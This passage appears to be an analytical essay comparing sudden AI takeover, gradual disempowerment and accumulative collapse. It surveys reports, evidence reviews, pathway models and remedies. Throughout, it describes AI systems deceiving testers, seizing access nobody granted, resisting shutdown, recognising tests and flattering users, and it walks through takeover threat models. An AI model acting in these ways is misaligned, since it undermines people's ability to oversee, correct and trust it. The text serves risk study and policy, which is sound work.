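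## Sudden and gradual accounts compared

People who fear a sudden AI takeover look for different evidence from people who fear a slow loss of human influence. A hospital could learn how much its doctors needed its AI software by switching it off for six months, but this would show almost nothing about whether a far more capable system might seize control of a country's power grid. A government could therefore guard well against one danger while neglecting the other.

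The table divides the slow accounts in two because they end differently. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions keep working but stop serving people. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, damage builds up until the institutions fail.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
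| Hostility | Not needed, since indifference is enough | Not needed | Only in people who use AI to attack |
| Goal-directed system | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Superhuman ability | Needed in fields that bring power, such as hacking | Not at first, but eventually machines do nearly all work better or more cheaply | Not needed |
| Human error | Builders give a system the wrong goals or too much access | Not needed, since each step can make sense to whoever takes it | Many small faults that nobody repairs in time |
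| Speed | A short episode, perhaps after long preparation | Years or decades | Years of decline, then a rapid collapse |
| Warning signs | Systems deceive testers, take access nobody gave them or resist shutdown | People approve what they haven't checked, and governments rely less on workers' taxes | Failures spread further and take longer to repair |
| Point of no return | The system can keep running against people's wishes | People agree that they want change but can't bring it about | A shock destroys more than the survivors can rebuild |
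| Main remedy | Safer goals, restricted access, contained tests | Wider ownership and political power, agreements between rivals | Backups and faster repair |

Better engineering could prevent a sudden takeover, because somebody has to build the dangerous system and give it access to what it needs. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because competitors like the 100 firms can profit from steps that harm everyone.

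The harm also appears at different times. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades a loss of control by its severity and how hard it is to interrupt. In a sudden takeover, both would rise together. In gradual disempowerment, the arrangement would become hard to interrupt while people were still comfortable, and severe harm would come later, if at all. A warning triggered only by severe harm would therefore come too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of the same problem in armies, where human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before it was gone. It suggests long-term studies that could detect the trend earlier.

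### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), part of a series chaired by Bengio and requested by world leaders at a 2023 summit, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight, for instance by hiding their actions or making themselves hard to shut down. They might do this because training gave them goals nobody intended, or because somebody designed them to.

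In the passive kind, people stop overseeing AI systems. The systems' decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to supervise properly, or people may trust the systems so much that they no longer check. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. This is close to the drift Kaczynski described.

The distinction between active and passive is separate from the one between sudden and gradual. Many systems could actively undermine oversight a little at a time over years, while a government could hand its missile defences to software within a week, during a crisis in which people reacted too slowly.

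In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) devote the chapter on loss of control to the active kind. They name three conditions for it: a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. They define the capabilities by what a system does, without assuming the system is conscious. According to a footnote, a later chapter on human autonomy partly covers scenarios similar to passive loss of control.

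That later chapter is mainly about individuals. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people worked with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Passive loss of control might begin this way, but these lapses fall far short of a country being unable to change course. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that such individual effects could add up to wider social harm "highly speculative" and say methods for measuring it are lacking.

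The writing group was familiar with the argument it treated this way, since its members included Duvenaud and Douglas, two of Kulveit's co-authors, as well as Kasirzadeh. Companies also concentrate on active loss of control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Meta looks for systems that detect when someone is testing or monitoring them, and xAI measures deception and sycophancy. Sycophancy also matters for passive loss of control, because users have less reason to check the advice of a system that flatters them.

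The evidence about active loss of control is better organised, though still weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of them judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. Researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because they can't responsibly let a system try to copy itself across the internet.

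The review covers models only up to mid-2025. A year later, the attack on Hugging Face accidentally provided a realistic setting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The panel also found that people had overlooked basic security practices, so human error contributed. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control. Bengio is one of the panel's chairs, so its agreement with his earlier report is not independent confirmation.

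Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control out of their review, but real examples exist on a small scale. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers in an armed conflict who approved targets selected by an AI system in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and didn't examine how the system had classified the person. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way of changing the outcome. These officers may have had the authority, but they had little evidence and almost no time. Their army could order them to spend an hour on each target, so this failure of oversight is still reversible.

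### A model of the gradual pathway

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models sudden and gradual loss of control as chains from hazard to event to consequence. In the sudden case, a superintelligent system creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. In the gradual case, AI becomes capable of many tasks, its use spreads, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive, resulting in a loss of autonomy.

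The evidence gets thinner towards the end of the gradual chain.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Capable AI leads to widespread use | Measured: nearly a fifth of US firms used AI in early 2026 |
| Widespread use displaces workers | Mixed: fewer young Americans work in exposed jobs, but Danish records show almost no effect |
| Displaced workers can't afford basic needs | Assumed: this depends on welfare, taxes and who owns the machines |
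| People without enough income lose their autonomy | Assumed: voters with little income of their own can still have influence |

Chin doesn't assign probabilities to the four links, and small differences in them would greatly change the probability of the whole chain. If each link had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have a 66% chance of holding. At 70% per link, that chance would fall to 24%. People might also lose their autonomy in other ways, for example if their government no longer needed soldiers.

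Chin also combines two different dangers. He defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of disruptions that ends in a critical event, which is Kasirzadeh's account, but the chain of events he presents comes from Kulveit and colleagues. His historical comparison, the flash crash of 2010, fits only Kasirzadeh's account. Automated trading took years to spread, and then share prices fell within minutes, erasing almost $1 trillion. But prices rebounded in less than half an hour, so the crash is a better example of recovery than of permanent loss.

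Such a model can include numbers that have little evidence behind them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, a rate it takes from research on organisations that outsource work and on people who rely on AI. One of the studies it cites found that people lost 10% to 15% of a skill per month. Even a 10% monthly loss would remove 72% in a year if it continued, so the 8% annual rate doesn't follow directly from that study. The paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%. By itself, a 3% yearly loss would halve an institution's capacity in about 23 years, while a 15% loss would do so in little more than four.

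### How one danger could lead to another

Dependence can make a takeover more likely to succeed even if the AI stays the same. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that some system tries to seize control, and that people with working backups and limits on its access would stop 99 attempts out of 100. The chance of a successful takeover over twenty years would be about 0.2%. If people gave the systems wider access and let the backups decay until people could stop only half the attempts, the chance would be nearly 10%. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a similar "state of vulnerability", in which systems already have enough access that later misalignment, or a malfunction, could cause a loss of control.

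Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to a human one, the Chilean coup of 1973. Six months before the coup, President Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44%. But his government relied on the armed forces for its security and had no substitute, so he could do little once they turned against him. The dictatorship that followed ended after 17 years, so the takeover was not permanent.

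A failed takeover could also slow dependence by frightening people into stricter controls. The attack on Hugging Face was not a takeover attempt, but it had a similar effect on developers. Verma (2026, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*) reports that laboratories moved quickly to lock their systems down, though she thinks their ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind. Everyone else could become either less or more willing to depend on AI. A bank might delay giving an AI system access to its accounts, or it might trust the system more because the developer had promised stronger safeguards. If those safeguards were mainly other AI systems, they would add to the dependence.

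A sudden takeover might also come before gradual effects had time to matter. Machines capable enough for the late stages of gradual disempowerment could probably take control by force. Gradual disempowerment can therefore run its full course only if those machines don't try to take control, or if something stops them. Preventing a takeover would still leave the slower danger in place.

### What the next few years could show

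If the sudden account is right, more capable systems should keep taking access that nobody gave them, and developers should find this behaviour hard to remove. Evidence against the account would be several generations of stronger systems doing this less and less while working for long periods with wide access. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough, because models now regularly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues report. A few years without a takeover would not be enough either, since on this account a takeover would not come until systems are capable enough to succeed.

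Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI use to rise, so rising use is a poor test of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also implies that organisations will seldom take work back from AI, even when it serves people badly, and that governments will become less responsive to citizens. If hospitals and ministries often withdrew AI and recovered within months, that would count against the argument. Stronger evidence against it would be parliaments that kept passing popular laws AI companies opposed, while those companies paid a growing share of all taxes.

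The view that dependence is ordinary should also be tested. It would be hard to defend if people knew that a system was harming them and wanted to leave it, but still hadn't managed to after ten years. The test for accumulative collapse is how quickly societies recover. If attacks and failures became more frequent but societies recovered from them faster, the damage would not be accumulating.

Jedlička points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues say their argument needs no single transformative advance, but it does need many smaller ones. If progress stopped in 2027, a sudden takeover would become much less likely. Gradual disempowerment would probably stall partway, leaving people reliant on AI for much of their work but governments still in need of people.

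### Where remedies agree and where they compete

Some precautions make sense on every account. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which organisations could use to check whether their staff rely too heavily on AI. A power company might run for a day without its AI software to find out whether the off switch works, whether its engineers can still do the job and which other systems fail. The main obstacle is that people use AI to save effort, so working without it gives up some of that benefit.

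Limits on what a system may do without separate approval would also help against both kinds of loss of control. Suppose one official has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her about 29 seconds for each. If only the 40 most important decisions need her approval, she has 12 minutes for each. The limits would leave the system with less power to misuse, and she could review each decision more carefully. Auditors would still have to check samples of the other 960, in case the system or its owner had misclassified an important decision as a minor one.

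Other remedies compete for money and attention. Chin would address sudden loss of control mainly during development, by stopping work on systems that approach dangerous abilities, and gradual loss mainly after release, because people want capable AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists assessing loss-of-control risk separately from assessing AI's downstream impact. A regulator filling ten new posts might have to choose between people who can test models for deception and people who can track a ministry's decisions over a decade.

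Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. They also warn against demanding the same standard of evidence for every risk, because dangers with complicated causes take longer to document. That warning applies even more to gradual disempowerment, which no laboratory can reproduce. A funder who paid only for quick, clear experiments would mostly support research on active loss of control.

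A remedy for one danger can make another worse. A central switch that could stop every AI system in a country would be valuable during an AI takeover. But once hospitals, banks and the police relied on those systems, whoever held the switch could threaten the whole country with it. The law could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the switch, though the delay might allow a takeover to succeed.
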